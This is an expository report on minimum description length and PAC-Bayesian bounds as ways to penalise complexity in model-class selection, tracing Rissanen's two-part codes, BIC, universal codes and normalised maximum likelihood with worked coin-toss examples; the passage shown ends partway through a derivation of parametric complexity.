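# Minimum description length and PAC-Bayesian bounds: two ways to penalise complexity when choosing among model classes

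## The problem of choosing a model class, and the ideas both methods use

Minimum description length (MDL) and PAC-Bayesian bounds are two methods for deciding how complex a statistical model a given set of data can support. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, and PAC-Bayesian bounds were developed in machine learning theory in 1997 and 1998. Both methods start from a prior, a set of weights that the user assigns to the candidate models before seeing any data. Both penalise each model by minus the logarithm of its weight, so a model with little weight is chosen only if it fits much better than its rivals. In MDL, the penalty is the length in bits of a message that describes the model. In PAC-Bayesian theory, it helps set a limit on how far error on new data can exceed error on the data already seen.

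### Why the best fit goes to the flexible class

Suppose a student drops a ball and measures how far it has fallen at ten different moments, with a little random error in each measurement. She could fit a second-degree polynomial, which has three coefficients, or a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten. The ninth-degree curve will fit her measurements exactly, whatever they are, because a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten such points. It will typically fit a second set of measurements badly.

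In this report, a *model* is one specific curve or probability distribution, such as 5x² + 4x + 3. A *model class* is the set of all models of one form, such as all second-degree polynomials. M_j stands for the j-th class under comparison, and k for the number of free parameters in a class. Usage varies. For example, Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls the single curve a "point hypothesis" and the whole set a "model".

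Every second-degree polynomial is also a ninth-degree one with seven coefficients set to zero, so the best fit in the larger class cannot be worse than the best fit in the smaller one. Grünwald and Roos (2019) write in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that when classes nest in this way, anyone who picks the best fit will pick the largest class, except on very special data. Picking the best fit can also mislead when the classes have the same number of parameters. Grünwald recounts an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two laws from psychophysics that relate, for example, the intensity of a light to its perceived brightness. Fechner's law, y = a ln(x + b), and Stevens' law, y = ax^b, each have two parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law, with noise, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of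 the trials.

This is overfitting, in which the fitted model follows the random error in the sample as well as the pattern. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated it with time series in which each value depended on the previous three, plus noise. They fitted autoregressions, models that predict a value from the k values before it, for every k from 1 to 15. Loss on the fitted data, averaged over 50 repetitions, fell with every increase in k at every sample size from 100 to 3,000, but loss on fresh data was lowest at the true order, three. When they raised the true order to ten, order ten again predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations. With 100 or 500 it did not, because the error in estimating so many coefficients outweighed the benefit of including them. A class that contains the true model can therefore predict worse than a simpler class when the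 sample is small.

### Loss and risk

A loss function measures fit by giving each prediction a number, higher for a worse prediction. In classification the usual choice is 0–1 error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For models that output probabilities, the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, when it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, one who gave it 1/8 loses three bits, and one who gave it 0 loses infinitely many. The two measures can disagree sharply. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51, when there are two labels, has zero 0–1 error but loses nearly one bit per observation.

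The *risk* of a model is its average loss on new data from the same source as the sample. It cannot be computed because the source is unknown, so we compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss over the n observations in the sample. The empirical risk of a model chosen before the data arrive equals its risk on average, but if a model is chosen for its low empirical risk, that figure is usually lower than its risk, because the best result among many candidates is partly due to luck. In a richer class, luck can lower the best empirical risk further.

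### Bits and probabilities

MDL measures the prior penalty in code length, and PAC-Bayesian theory measures it in probability. The two measures are interchangeable, as a code for four symbols shows.

| Symbol | Codeword | Length in bits | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| c | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| d | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

No codeword here is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a long run of them without commas. Codes with this property are prefix codes. The Kraft inequality states that the codeword lengths L of any prefix code satisfy

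Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1,

and that any list of lengths satisfying it belongs to some prefix code. For the table the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the budget is spent. Shorten d to two bits while leaving the rest alone, and the sum rises to 9/8; no prefix code has those lengths.

The terms 2^(−L) are positive and add up to at most one, so every prefix code corresponds to a probability distribution, perhaps with some probability left over. Conversely, every distribution p corresponds to a prefix code with lengths −log₂ p, rounded up to whole bits. MDL ignores the rounding, which, as Grünwald points out, adds at most one bit when the code is designed for the whole sample at once.

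Now let a, b, c and d stand for four models. Giving model d a prior weight of 1/8 is equivalent to giving it a 3-bit name. Neither requires the user to believe that d has a one in eight chance of being true. The weights are a way of distributing a limited number of short names among the models.

The user has to fix the code before seeing the data, because afterwards one can always invent a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword "1". With a code fixed beforehand, at most a fraction 2^(−b) of all binary sequences of a given length can shrink by more than b bits. A sequence of fair coin tosses therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shrinking by more than 20 bits, so a description that short is evidence of a pattern. In both methods, the user must also fix the prior before seeing the data.

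PAC-Bayesian theory mostly deals with distributions over models, not single models, so it needs a penalty based on the prior for a whole distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of log(ρ/π) over models drawn from ρ. With the last column of the table as the prior π, a distribution ρ that puts all its weight on d has a divergence of log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits, the length of d's codeword. A ρ that splits its weight evenly between c and d has a divergence of log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits, so splitting the weight between two models that fit equally well lowers the penalty by one bit. The divergence is never negative. It is zero if ρ equals π, and infinite if ρ puts weight on a model that has none under π.

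For messages, the same quantity is the average number of bits wasted per symbol by using a code made for a different distribution. If a source emits the four symbols equally often, the code made for it uses 2 bits per symbol, while the code in the table uses an average of 2.25. The difference of 0.25 bits is the divergence of the uniform distribution from the table's distribution. Papers on PAC-Bayesian bounds generally use natural logarithms, so one bit equals about 0.69 in their units.

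### What "probably approximately correct" promises

The "PAC" in PAC-Bayesian stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of guarantee that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The paper illustrates it with an urn of marbles of different types, in unknown proportions. If there are ten types, Valiant's formula shows that 2,921 random draws are enough to make it more than 99% probable that the types drawn account for at least 99% of the urn. The guarantee is approximate because the sample may miss some rare types, and only probable because an unusual sample could miss types that make up more than 1% of the urn. The same number of draws is enough whatever the proportions of the ten types.

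A PAC guarantee about error has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the risk is below a stated number. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The probability refers to the sampling, so if someone computed such bounds on many fresh samples with δ = 0.01, at most one in a hundred would be wrong in the long run.

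The standard guarantees hold whatever the source of the data, but only if the observations are independent and the new data come from the same source as the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people who live at high altitude. A guarantee for a diagnostic model fitted to patients at sea level does not extend to them.

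The guarantee loosens as the number of candidate models grows. For 0–1 error and a single model fixed in advance, Alquier shows that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ. If the user picks the best of M models after seeing the data, the bound must hold for all M at once, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048 for one model and 0.076 for the best of 1,024. Under equal prior weights, each of those 1,024 models has a weight of 1/1,024, which corresponds to a code length of ten bits, and these ten bits account for the 0.028 increase in the margin.

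### Three aims

People who choose a model class may want to find the true class, predict well, or certify an error rate. Discussions of model selection often do not distinguish these aims, though a rule that serves one can fail at another.

Finding the true class presupposes that one of the candidates contains the source. A rule is *consistent* if its probability of picking the smallest such class tends to one as the sample grows. For prediction, the chosen class only needs a risk close to the lowest among the candidates. Ding and colleagues remark that a class that beat a few close competitors by luck may be good enough for prediction, but could badly mislead a scientist who read a law of nature into it. Often no candidate contains the source. In another of their simulations, no finite-order autoregression was true, and the order that predicted best kept rising with the sample size.

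The two aims favour different penalties. For each parameter, Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from 1973, subtracts a fixed amount from the log-likelihood, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts an amount that grows with the logarithm of n. The proof in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026), a study of factor analysis, relies on this growth. It allows a needlessly large class to gain log-likelihood of order log log n by chance. BIC's penalty grows faster than that gain, but a constant penalty cannot, so the proof does not extend to AIC. However, *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) notes that predictions based on AIC typically approach the optimum faster.

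This defect extends beyond the two formulas. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Yang proved in 2005 that in regression no selection rule can both be consistent and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes a partial solution, which is to select one class if you want a class, but to predict with a weighted average over all of them.

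Certifying an error rate is a different goal, because a certificate can be reliable without being close to the true rate. A valid certificate of 0.12 may belong to a model whose risk is 0.05, or to a class that another candidate would have beaten. The simplest certificate comes from a test set, which is data that played no part in choosing the model. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to report such a bound routinely. He added that bounds computed from the training data can sometimes guide the learning itself. Used this way, a certificate becomes a selection rule that picks the candidate with the lowest bound.

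Rissanen built MDL to find the regularities in the data at hand, which under log loss amounts to predicting well. Grünwald treats recovering a true class as a sanity check on the method rather than its goal. PAC-Bayesian bounds were built for certification. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) wanted to let users express their expectations in a prior and still have a guarantee that holds for every source of independent data.

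### What a bit of prior cost is worth

A coin is tossed 100 times and lands heads 60 times. Encoding the tosses takes 100 bits with a fair-coin model, the only member of its class. The class of all coins includes one with a 0.6 chance of heads, which reduces this to 97.1 bits. The total length of model and data is therefore shorter with the biased coin only if stating it takes less than 2.9 bits more than stating the fair coin.

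That sum trades one bit of prior penalty for one bit of fit. The error margins above imply a different rate. Under them, a model with ten more bits of prior penalty is worth choosing if it makes at least 28 fewer mistakes on a sample of 1,000. On a sample of 100,000 it must make at least 280 fewer, which is a tenth as large as a share of the sample. How much better a model must fit to justify one more bit of prior penalty evidently depends on the loss, the sample size and what the user means to do with the answer.

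## Coding the parameters: Rissanen's first method, 1968 to 1983

Whether the biased coin in the last example was the better choice depends on how precisely a sender states its 0.6 chance of heads. A rough value takes few bits but fits the tosses less well, while an exact value may need infinitely many digits. Two computer scientists in Sydney worked out the best compromise in 1968 for sorting things into kinds. Ten years later, Rissanen used the same idea to choose among model classes in general.

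### Classification as a short message

In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) asked how many kinds a collection contains when nobody has defined the kinds beforehand. They imagined sending all the measurements as a message. The sender can list the raw numbers, or she can first describe a few kinds by giving the typical value and spread of each measurement within each kind. She then states which kind each object belongs to and how far it departs from the typical values. If the objects cluster, the departures are small and take few bits, which can save more bits than the descriptions use. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest complete message.

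As with polynomials, fit alone would always favour more kinds. Once the descriptions count towards the length, the total has a minimum. Wallace and Boulton wrote a program to look for it and ran it on about 30 measurements of each of 217 seal skulls, from six species. They did not tell the program the seals' sex or where they came from. It found seven kinds, which corresponded fairly closely to the males and females of the species with enough skulls in the sample. It could not separate two of the species, but Wallace and Boulton also had trouble telling those skulls apart by eye. It also put seven of the 15 males of another species with the females. These were the younger males, which look more like females. The test showed that the measure could recover a known classification reasonably well, but they had not yet compared it with other numerical methods.

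### Rissanen's two-part code

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, started from time series. The number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the model used to describe it, so he looked for the model that required the fewest. In an autoregression, for example, this method estimates the coefficients and their number, k, at once. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the coefficients that make the data most probable, but it cannot pick k, so statisticians needed a separate hypothesis test for that.

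The description is a two-part code. Its total length is

(bits to state k and the k parameters) + (−log₂ of the probability that the stated model gives the data).

Wallace and Boulton had used such a code for one problem. In *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, Hansen and Yu credit Rissanen with turning the idea into a general principle for statistical modelling.

Most real numbers have infinitely many digits, so the sender must round the values in both parts of the message, the parameters and the data. Rounding every measurement to the nearest millimetre instead of the nearest centimetre adds the same number of bits under every model, so it does not affect the comparison. The precision of the parameters does affect it, because some classes have more parameters to state than others.

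### How finely to round

Suppose a class has one parameter θ, whose possible values fill a range of length R, and let θ̂ be the value that fits the data best. Sender and receiver agree on a grid of values a distance s apart, and the sender rounds θ̂ to the nearest grid value and transmits it. Code lengths are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) because natural logarithms simplify the algebra.

The grid has R/s values, so naming one of them takes ln(R/s) nats. Halving the spacing always adds one bit.

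Rounding also makes the fit worse. Suppose it moves θ a small distance e away from θ̂. The total log loss is at its lowest at θ̂, so its slope there is zero, and the increase depends on the curvature:

extra loss ≈ ½ n J e².

J is the curvature of the log loss for an average observation, and measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. The factor n appears because the total loss is a sum over n observations.

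If the rounding error e is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, the average of e² is s²/12. On average, then, naming the parameter and rounding it together cost

ln R − ln s + n J s²/24.

The derivative with respect to s is −1/s + n J s/12, which is zero when

s = √(12/(nJ)).

At this spacing, the loss of fit is half a nat, or 0.72 bits, for any sample size. Stating the grid value takes ln R + ½ ln(nJ/12) nats. Only the ½ ln n part of the total grows with the sample, so each parameter adds about ½ ln n nats to the message length. With four times as much data, the best spacing is half as wide, and the sender states one more binary digit.

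Wallace and Boulton had already made this calculation for the mean of n measurements with standard deviation σ. In that case J is 1/σ², and the best spacing is σ√(12/n). They also noticed that, for proportions, the best rounding interval is about as wide as the expected error in the estimate, so further digits would mostly describe noise.

*Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen* (Lanterman, 2000) reports that Rissanen adopted their averaging argument in 1978. By 1983 he preferred to plan for the largest possible rounding error, s/2, because this required no assumption about where in the interval the error falls. The extra loss is then nJs²/8, and the best spacing is 2/√(nJ). This grid is about 1.7 times finer than the one averaging gives, but the code length for a parameter still grows as ½ log n.

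With k parameters, and leaving out everything that does not grow with n, the total length is approximately

−log p(data | θ̂) + (k/2) log n.

Rissanen's rule is to compute this for every class and choose the one with the smallest result. Any extra bits used to encode the parameters must therefore shorten the encoding of the data by at least as many bits.

### A thousand tosses

A coin is tossed 1,000 times. Class M_0 contains only the fair coin. Class M_1 contains every possible coin, and its one parameter θ is the chance of heads. If the two classes have equal weight, naming either one takes one bit, so that bit can be left out of the comparison.

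Under M_0 each toss takes one bit, so the message is 1,000 bits long whatever the result. Suppose there are 550 heads. The best-fitting coin in M_1 has θ̂ = 0.55, and with it a head takes 0.863 bits and a tail 1.152 bits, so the tosses take 992.8 bits. Stating the parameter adds ½ log₂ 1,000 = 5.0 bits, for a total of 997.8. M_1 is selected because its message is 2.2 bits shorter.

With 540 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best coin in M_1 shortens the code for the tosses to 995.4 bits. Adding 5.0 bits for the parameter brings the total to 1,000.4, so the fair coin is chosen because it needs only 1,000. M_1 is chosen once there are 542 heads. The fair coin is also chosen in the earlier example of 60 heads in 100 tosses, because the best coin in M_1 saves 2.9 bits but its parameter takes ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3 bits.

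Encoding the parameter takes more bits as the sample grows, but the evidence for a real bias grows much faster. In a million tosses the parameter takes 10.0 bits, and 501,859 heads are enough to offset them. That is a bias of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 4.2 needed in a thousand tosses. Wallace and Boulton likewise observed that as a collection grows, the shortest message becomes more likely to separate kinds that differ only slightly.

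False alarms also become rarer. With a fair coin, the rule wrongly chooses M_1 in just under 1% of runs of 1,000 tosses, and in about 1 in 5,000 runs of a million tosses. If the penalty stayed at 5.0 bits, the false alarm rate would stay just under 1% however long the run, so in this example the rule is consistent because the penalty grows.

### Schwarz's formula and the missing constants

The statistician Gideon Schwarz arrived at the same penalty in 1978 without using codes, in a formula called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For each class, he put a prior over the parameters and averaged the probability that the models assign to the data, weighted by that prior. Classes with a higher average are more probable after seeing the data.

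The average is hard to compute exactly, but in a large sample almost all of it comes from models close to θ̂. The probability of the data, plotted against θ, has a narrow peak there, of width proportional to 1/√n. A prior spread smoothly over the whole range puts a share of its weight roughly proportional to 1/√n under the peak. The average is therefore roughly the best fit's probability times a constant over √n, and its negative logarithm contains the term ½ log n. With k parameters the term is (k/2) log n. Schwarz's peak and Rissanen's grid cell have widths of the same order because n observations are too few to distinguish values of θ much closer together than 1/√n.

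The (k/2) log n penalty comes from spreading prior probability over the parameters *within* a class. Lanterman warns against the common misreading of it as a prior belief that classes with many parameters are less likely to be true. Schwarz's derivation allows any prior over the classes, and the final formula omits that prior because its contribution does not grow with n.

The formula omits several terms that do not grow with n, including the range R or the prior density at θ̂, the curvature J (usually called the Fisher information), and a constant that depends on the method of rounding. These terms make no difference in a large enough sample, but a thousand tosses may be too few. The statistician David Draper proposed keeping one of them, which changes the penalty to (k/2) log(n/2π). The table shows the total length under M_1 for several ways of calculating the parameter's code length. A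 total below 1,000 favours M_1.

| Cost of the parameter | Bits | Total, 550 heads | Total, 540 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ log₂ n | 5.0 | 997.8 | 1,000.4 |
| ½ log₂(n/2π), Draper's version | 3.7 | 996.4 | 999.0 |
| Best grid for the average error, about 18 values | 4.9 | 997.7 | 1,000.3 |
| Best grid for the largest error, about 32 values | 5.7 | 998.5 | 1,001.1 |
| Every possible proportion of heads, 1,001 values | 10.0 | 1,002.7 | 1,005.3 |

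The two grids in the middle include the loss from rounding. For this coin they come close to ½ log₂ n because the omitted terms happen to nearly cancel. Draper's version reverses the decision for 540 heads, and an unnecessarily fine grid reverses it for 550. Lanterman reports that neither Schwarz's formula nor Draper's is better in general, and that Draper advised checking such approximations against the full calculation. Lanterman adds that people often use these formulas without checking that their conditions hold, such as that the peak is smooth and roughly bell-shaped.

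When two classes have the same number of parameters, their penalties could differ only in the omitted terms. Fechner's law and Stevens' law, for example, both receive a penalty of log n, so the rule picks whichever fits better and makes the same mistakes as maximum likelihood.

### A code for whole numbers of any size

The chance of heads lies between 0 and 1, so a grid for it has a finite number of values. Many other parameters have no natural upper limit, so their grid values cannot all have equal weight. If every whole number had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would sum to infinity and break the Kraft inequality.

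Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, solved this with a code that has a codeword for every positive whole number. The information theorist Peter Elias had published a code of this kind in 1975. To see how such a code can work, imagine sending the number N in binary. This takes about log₂ N digits, but the receiver also has to know where the number ends. The sender can announce how many digits are coming, which takes about log₂ log₂ N more, then announce the length of that announcement, and so on until nothing remains to be announced. The lengths add up to

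log* N = log₂ N + log₂ log₂ N + log₂ log₂ log₂ N + …,

where the sum stops at the last positive term. Rissanen's code uses log* N + log₂ 2.865 bits. The constant, about 1.5 bits, makes the corresponding weights sum to one. The number 1 takes 1.5 bits, 16 takes 8.5, 1,000 takes 17.3 and a million takes 29.1. As N grows, the first term accounts for more and more of the length. Hansen and Yu report Rissanen's case for calling the code universal, which is that it gives essentially the shortest coding of large whole numbers.

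The sender turns a real parameter into a whole number by dividing it by the grid spacing and rounding. Suppose 400 readings of a lake's temperature have a mean of 18.4 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. With Rissanen's 1983 spacing, the grid values are 2 × 4/√400 = 0.4 °C apart. The mean is 46 steps from zero, and the log* code for 46 takes 11.2 bits. If the sender and receiver had known beforehand that the temperature lay between 0 and 40 °C, they could have numbered 100 grid values and used 6.6 bits. Not knowing the range therefore adds 4.6 bits.

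The method gives short codewords to numbers near zero, so the code length depends on where the scale puts zero. In kelvins, the same mean is 729 steps from zero and takes 16.7 bits. Changing the scale adds 5.5 bits to the parameter's code length, although the data and the models are the same. Lanterman considers the method most natural for nested classes, where setting a parameter to zero gives the smaller class, as with the coefficient of a cubic term in a polynomial. Zero then has a clear meaning, and it makes sense to give coefficients close to it short codewords.

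For several parameters at once, Rissanen divided the space of possible values into boxes and numbered the boxes in a spiral outward from the origin. The code length then includes a term for how far the parameters lie from the origin, measured in units of the precision that the data allow. In a large sample, (k/2) log n usually dominates this term. *Estimation of structure by minimum description length* keeps such a term and considers linear models fitted to data from a system that none of them can represent. The paper proves that the quantity inside the term's logarithm then grows without limit as n increases, while it stays bounded for a model with the right structure. The shortened formula, which drops the term, therefore omits evidence that the class is wrong.

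### A prior without beliefs

Under the log* code, the number 1 has a prior weight of 1/2.865, or about 0.35. Rissanen chose the weights so that the code would work tolerably well for numbers of any size, and again they do not express a belief. In his 1983 abstract, he wrote that such a prior "makes sense even when the parameter is an individual object", rather than something drawn at random. In a foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), he wrote more broadly that the aim is to find a good explanation of the data, not to estimate a "true" mechanism that generated them.

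Wallace thought of the same calculation as Bayesian inference. In the 1968 paper, the length of the part that describes the kinds is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of that description, so the shortest message identifies the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Wallace later developed the method under the name *minimum message length*. Lanterman quotes a 1987 paper in which Wallace and P. R. Freeman rejected Rissanen's universal prior. They held that "prior information always exists", and that a researcher should think about what it is and express it as well as possible.

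The disagreement has practical effects. Wallace minimised the average length of the message, which requires a distribution to average over. Rissanen came to prefer guarantees for the worst case. He mostly used the coded parameters to choose a class and then reported the maximum likelihood estimate, while Wallace took the parameter values in the shortest message as his estimates. If 20 random events occur in 10 hours, the maximum likelihood estimate of the rate is 2 per hour. Lanterman calculates estimates of 2.05 and 2.1 under two versions of Wallace's method with a nearly flat prior.

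The difference matters less for the choice of class than the argument over it suggests. The prior probability of a grid cell is the prior density there times the width of the cell, and Wallace and Boulton had themselves written that the important part of their penalty came from the width, not the shape of the density. The width supplies the ½ log n. Replacing one smooth prior with another changes only terms that stay the same as the sample grows. Those terms can still decide a close case, as the 540 heads show, and someone who knows that lake temperatures lie between 0 and 40 °C has good reason to use that knowledge.

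### Unused codewords

The two-part code has a weakness under either interpretation of the prior, because its length depends on choices about the grid that have nothing to do with the data. The user must decide where the grid starts, whether to plan for average or worst-case rounding, and what shape the cells should have when there are several parameters. With two parameters, for example, hexagonal cells do slightly better than rectangular ones.

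The best spacing also depends on the parameter estimate itself. For 1,000 tosses of a coin, the average-error formula gives a spacing of 0.054 when θ̂ = 0.55 and 0.024 when θ̂ = 0.95. The receiver cannot decode the parameter without knowing the grid, and a grid chosen after seeing the data breaks the rule that the code must be fixed in advance. The sender could state the spacing too, but she would have to round it to some precision, then state that precision, and so on. Wallace and Freeman avoided this regress by replacing the curvature in the actual data with its average over data that the model might produce. The sender and receiver can then work out the grid beforehand, with finer spacing in some regions than in others.

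Even a well-chosen grid wastes bits. The sender can describe any sequence of tosses with any of the grid values, by naming the value and encoding the tosses with that coin. She sends only the shortest of these messages, but the codewords for the others still use up part of the Kraft budget, which could have been used to shorten the messages she does send.

The waste is greatest on the finest grid in the table, where the sender states the exact proportion of heads. A coin with θ = 0.55 gives exactly 550 heads in 1,000 tosses only 2.5% of the time. So once the sender has stated 0.55, 97.5% of the remaining budget goes to sequences with a different number of heads, which she would have described with a different θ. On the 18-value grid, only about 8% of the budget goes unused for values of θ near the middle, which lengthens the message by about an eighth of a bit.

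Grünwald calls this first form of the method "crude two-part code MDL". Rissanen later wrote of "an inherent redundancy in earlier two-part codes", which a sharper code length removed. The exact-proportion code can be repaired by numbering only the sequences with 550 heads, because the receiver already knows the number of heads. Identifying the sequence then takes 987.5 bits instead of 992.8. With the 10.0 bits for the number of heads, the total is 997.4 bits, so M_1 again gives a shorter code than the fair coin.

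Hansen and Yu found the same kind of saving in stock market data. They recorded whether the volatility of the Dow Jones index rose or fell on each of 6,429 days, and it rose on 31% of them. A two-part code that included this proportion to full precision needed 5,789 bits. They then averaged each sequence's probability over all possible coin biases and used the code that corresponds to this average. It needed 5,782 bits, and they didn't have to encode a parameter or choose a grid.

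## One code length for a whole class: stochastic complexity, 1984 to 2012

From 1984 on, Rissanen reformulated MDL using codes that don't include parameter values, like the shorter code Hansen and Yu used for the stock market data.

A *universal code* for a class is one code, fixed beforehand, that is almost as short as the code of the best model in the class, whatever the data. It corresponds to a single probability distribution over data sets, written p̄_j for class M_j. MDL selects the class with the smallest value of

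−log w_j − log p̄_j(data),

where w_j is the weight of the class. One bit of penalty still has to save one bit of fit. The change lies in how many bits a class costs.

Grünwald and Roos explain why this protects against overfitting. The probabilities that p̄_j gives to all possible data sets add up to one, so a class with a short code for some data sets must have a long code for others. If each data set is instead given its probability under the best-fitting model in the class, the total can exceed one, and a large enough class could fit every data set perfectly.

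With a handful of classes, the user can give them all the same weight, so the first term is the same for each and cancels. With many classes, the first term can exceed the code length for the parameters. Grünwald and Roos consider a regression in which any subset of m variables may help to predict the outcome, which makes 2^m classes. A natural code first encodes how many variables the class uses, then which ones. Naming 3 variables out of 100 takes 24 bits in this code, and naming 50 takes 103. Three coefficients add only 15 bits when n is 1,000, at ½ log n each.

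### Mixtures and forecasts

The simplest universal code averages the probability of the data over the class:

p̄(data) = ∫ p_θ(data) w(θ) dθ.

Here w(θ) is a prior density over the parameters (π stands for the number 3.14… throughout this section). The integral is the *Bayesian mixture*, the average that Schwarz approximated. For n coin tosses with h heads and a uniform prior, it equals 1/[(n + 1) · C(n, h)], where C(n, h) is the number of sequences with h heads. This gives the same code length as the repaired code of the last section, which states the number of heads and then picks out the sequence.

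A second method makes forecasts. The sender and receiver predict each observation from the earlier ones, and the code length is the sum of the log losses:

−log p̄(data) = Σ −log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

In 1984, Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid both proposed predicting each observation from the earlier ones and adding up the code lengths. Dawid called this approach *prequential*, combining "predictive" and "sequential". The usual version fits the class to the observations so far and uses the fitted model to predict the next one. The predictions need some smoothing, because after a single toss that landed heads, the best-fitting coin always lands heads, and a tail on the second toss would require infinitely many bits. If the forecaster instead estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), the total code length exactly equals that of the uniform mixture.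 For example, the sequential predictions give heads, heads, tails a probability of ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and the mixture gives the same probability.

Any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of forecasts, each predicting the next observation from the earlier ones, so every universal code is also a way of predicting. The class with the shortest code, which MDL picks, is the one that predicted the sample best, with each forecast scored on an observation it had not used. Grünwald and Roos compare this to cross-validation, which also tests a model on data it was not fitted to, but MDL always predicts later observations from earlier ones and always uses log loss.

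### A code with the same regret for all data

The *regret* of a universal code is the number of bits by which it exceeds the code of the best model chosen with hindsight:

regret = −log p̄(data) + log p_θ̂(data).

The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov asked in 1987 which code has the smallest regret in the worst case. His answer takes the probability of each data set under its own best-fitting model and divides by the sum of all these probabilities:

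p_NML(x) = max_θ p_θ(x) / Σ_y max_θ p_θ(y).

The sum runs over every possible data set y of size n. The resulting code is called the *normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) code. An example with two coin tosses is enough to show how it works.

| Tosses | Best coin's probability | Uniform mixture | Regret, bits | NML | Regret, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| HT | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
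| TH | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 1.32 |
| TT | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1 | | 1 | |

The best coin's probabilities add up to 2.5, so NML divides each of them by 2.5, and its regret is log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits in every row. For any class, the regret of NML is

COMP = log Σ_y max_θ p_θ(y),

which does not depend on the data that actually occurred. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, prove in two lines that no other code has a smaller worst case. Any other distribution must give at least one data set a lower probability than NML does, because both add up to one. On that data set its regret is larger than COMP.

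COMP is MDL's measure of the complexity of a class. A class with one model has a COMP of zero, because the probabilities of a single distribution add up to one. If a class had eight models that never produced the same data, the sum would be eight and COMP would be three bits, enough to identify one of the eight. Real classes contain infinitely many models that overlap heavily, and the sum is the effective number of distinct models.

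In 1996 Rissanen defined the *stochastic complexity* of the data relative to the class as the NML code length, −log p_θ̂(data) + COMP. *Theory as data compression* (2026) still gives NML a central place, because it achieves the minimax regret and because COMP depends only on which distributions the class contains. The user therefore has no prior to choose, and the parameterisation does not matter. A uniform prior does depend on the parameterisation, since one spread evenly over a coin's chance of heads gives a different mixture from one spread evenly over the angle whose squared sine is that chance.

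A practical drawback of NML is that the user must know n in advance, because its forecasts depend on how long the experiment will last. For example, the probability it gives to heads on the first two tosses is 0.4 when n = 2 but 0.397 when n = 3.

### A floor under the penalty

Each of these codes has a regret of about (k/2) log n for well-behaved classes, the same amount that Rissanen had derived from rounding parameters. In 1984 he proved that this was not an accident of the coding method. Take any code at all, and any small number ε. If the data come from a model in the class, the code is longer on average than the source's own code by at least

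(1 − ε) (k/2) log n,

except for parameter values in a set whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem requires that the best-fitting parameters scatter around the true ones in roughly a bell curve.

The exceptions are unavoidable, because a code designed for a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads will do better than this on that coin. But no code can do so for many coins. Two coins whose chances of heads differ by several multiples of 1/√n produce largely different sequences, and the number of such coins that fit between 0 and 1 is proportional to √n. Their typical sequences must share the total of one that the Kraft inequality allows. Most coins can therefore get only a share of order 1/√n, which lengthens the codewords for their sequences by about ½ log n. With k parameters, the number of distinguishable models is of order n^(k/2). Later work by Rissanen, and by Barron and Nicolas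 Hengartner, reduced the exceptions to a set of zero volume.

Forecasting leads to the same figure. Barron and colleagues note that after t observations, the error in k estimated parameters adds about k/(2t) nats to the expected loss on the next observation. Summed from 1 to n, these additions total about (k/2) ln n. Learning the parameters from the data therefore adds as much to a forecaster's loss as stating them adds to a sender's code length.

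### Counting distinguishable models

The 1984 bound settles how the penalty grows but leaves out the constants, which decided the close cases among the coin tosses. Rissanen supplied them in 1996:

COMP = (k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ + o(1).

The o(1) term vanishes as n grows. I(θ) is the Fisher information, the curvature of the log loss averaged over data generated by the model θ. With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix and det I(θ) is its determinant.

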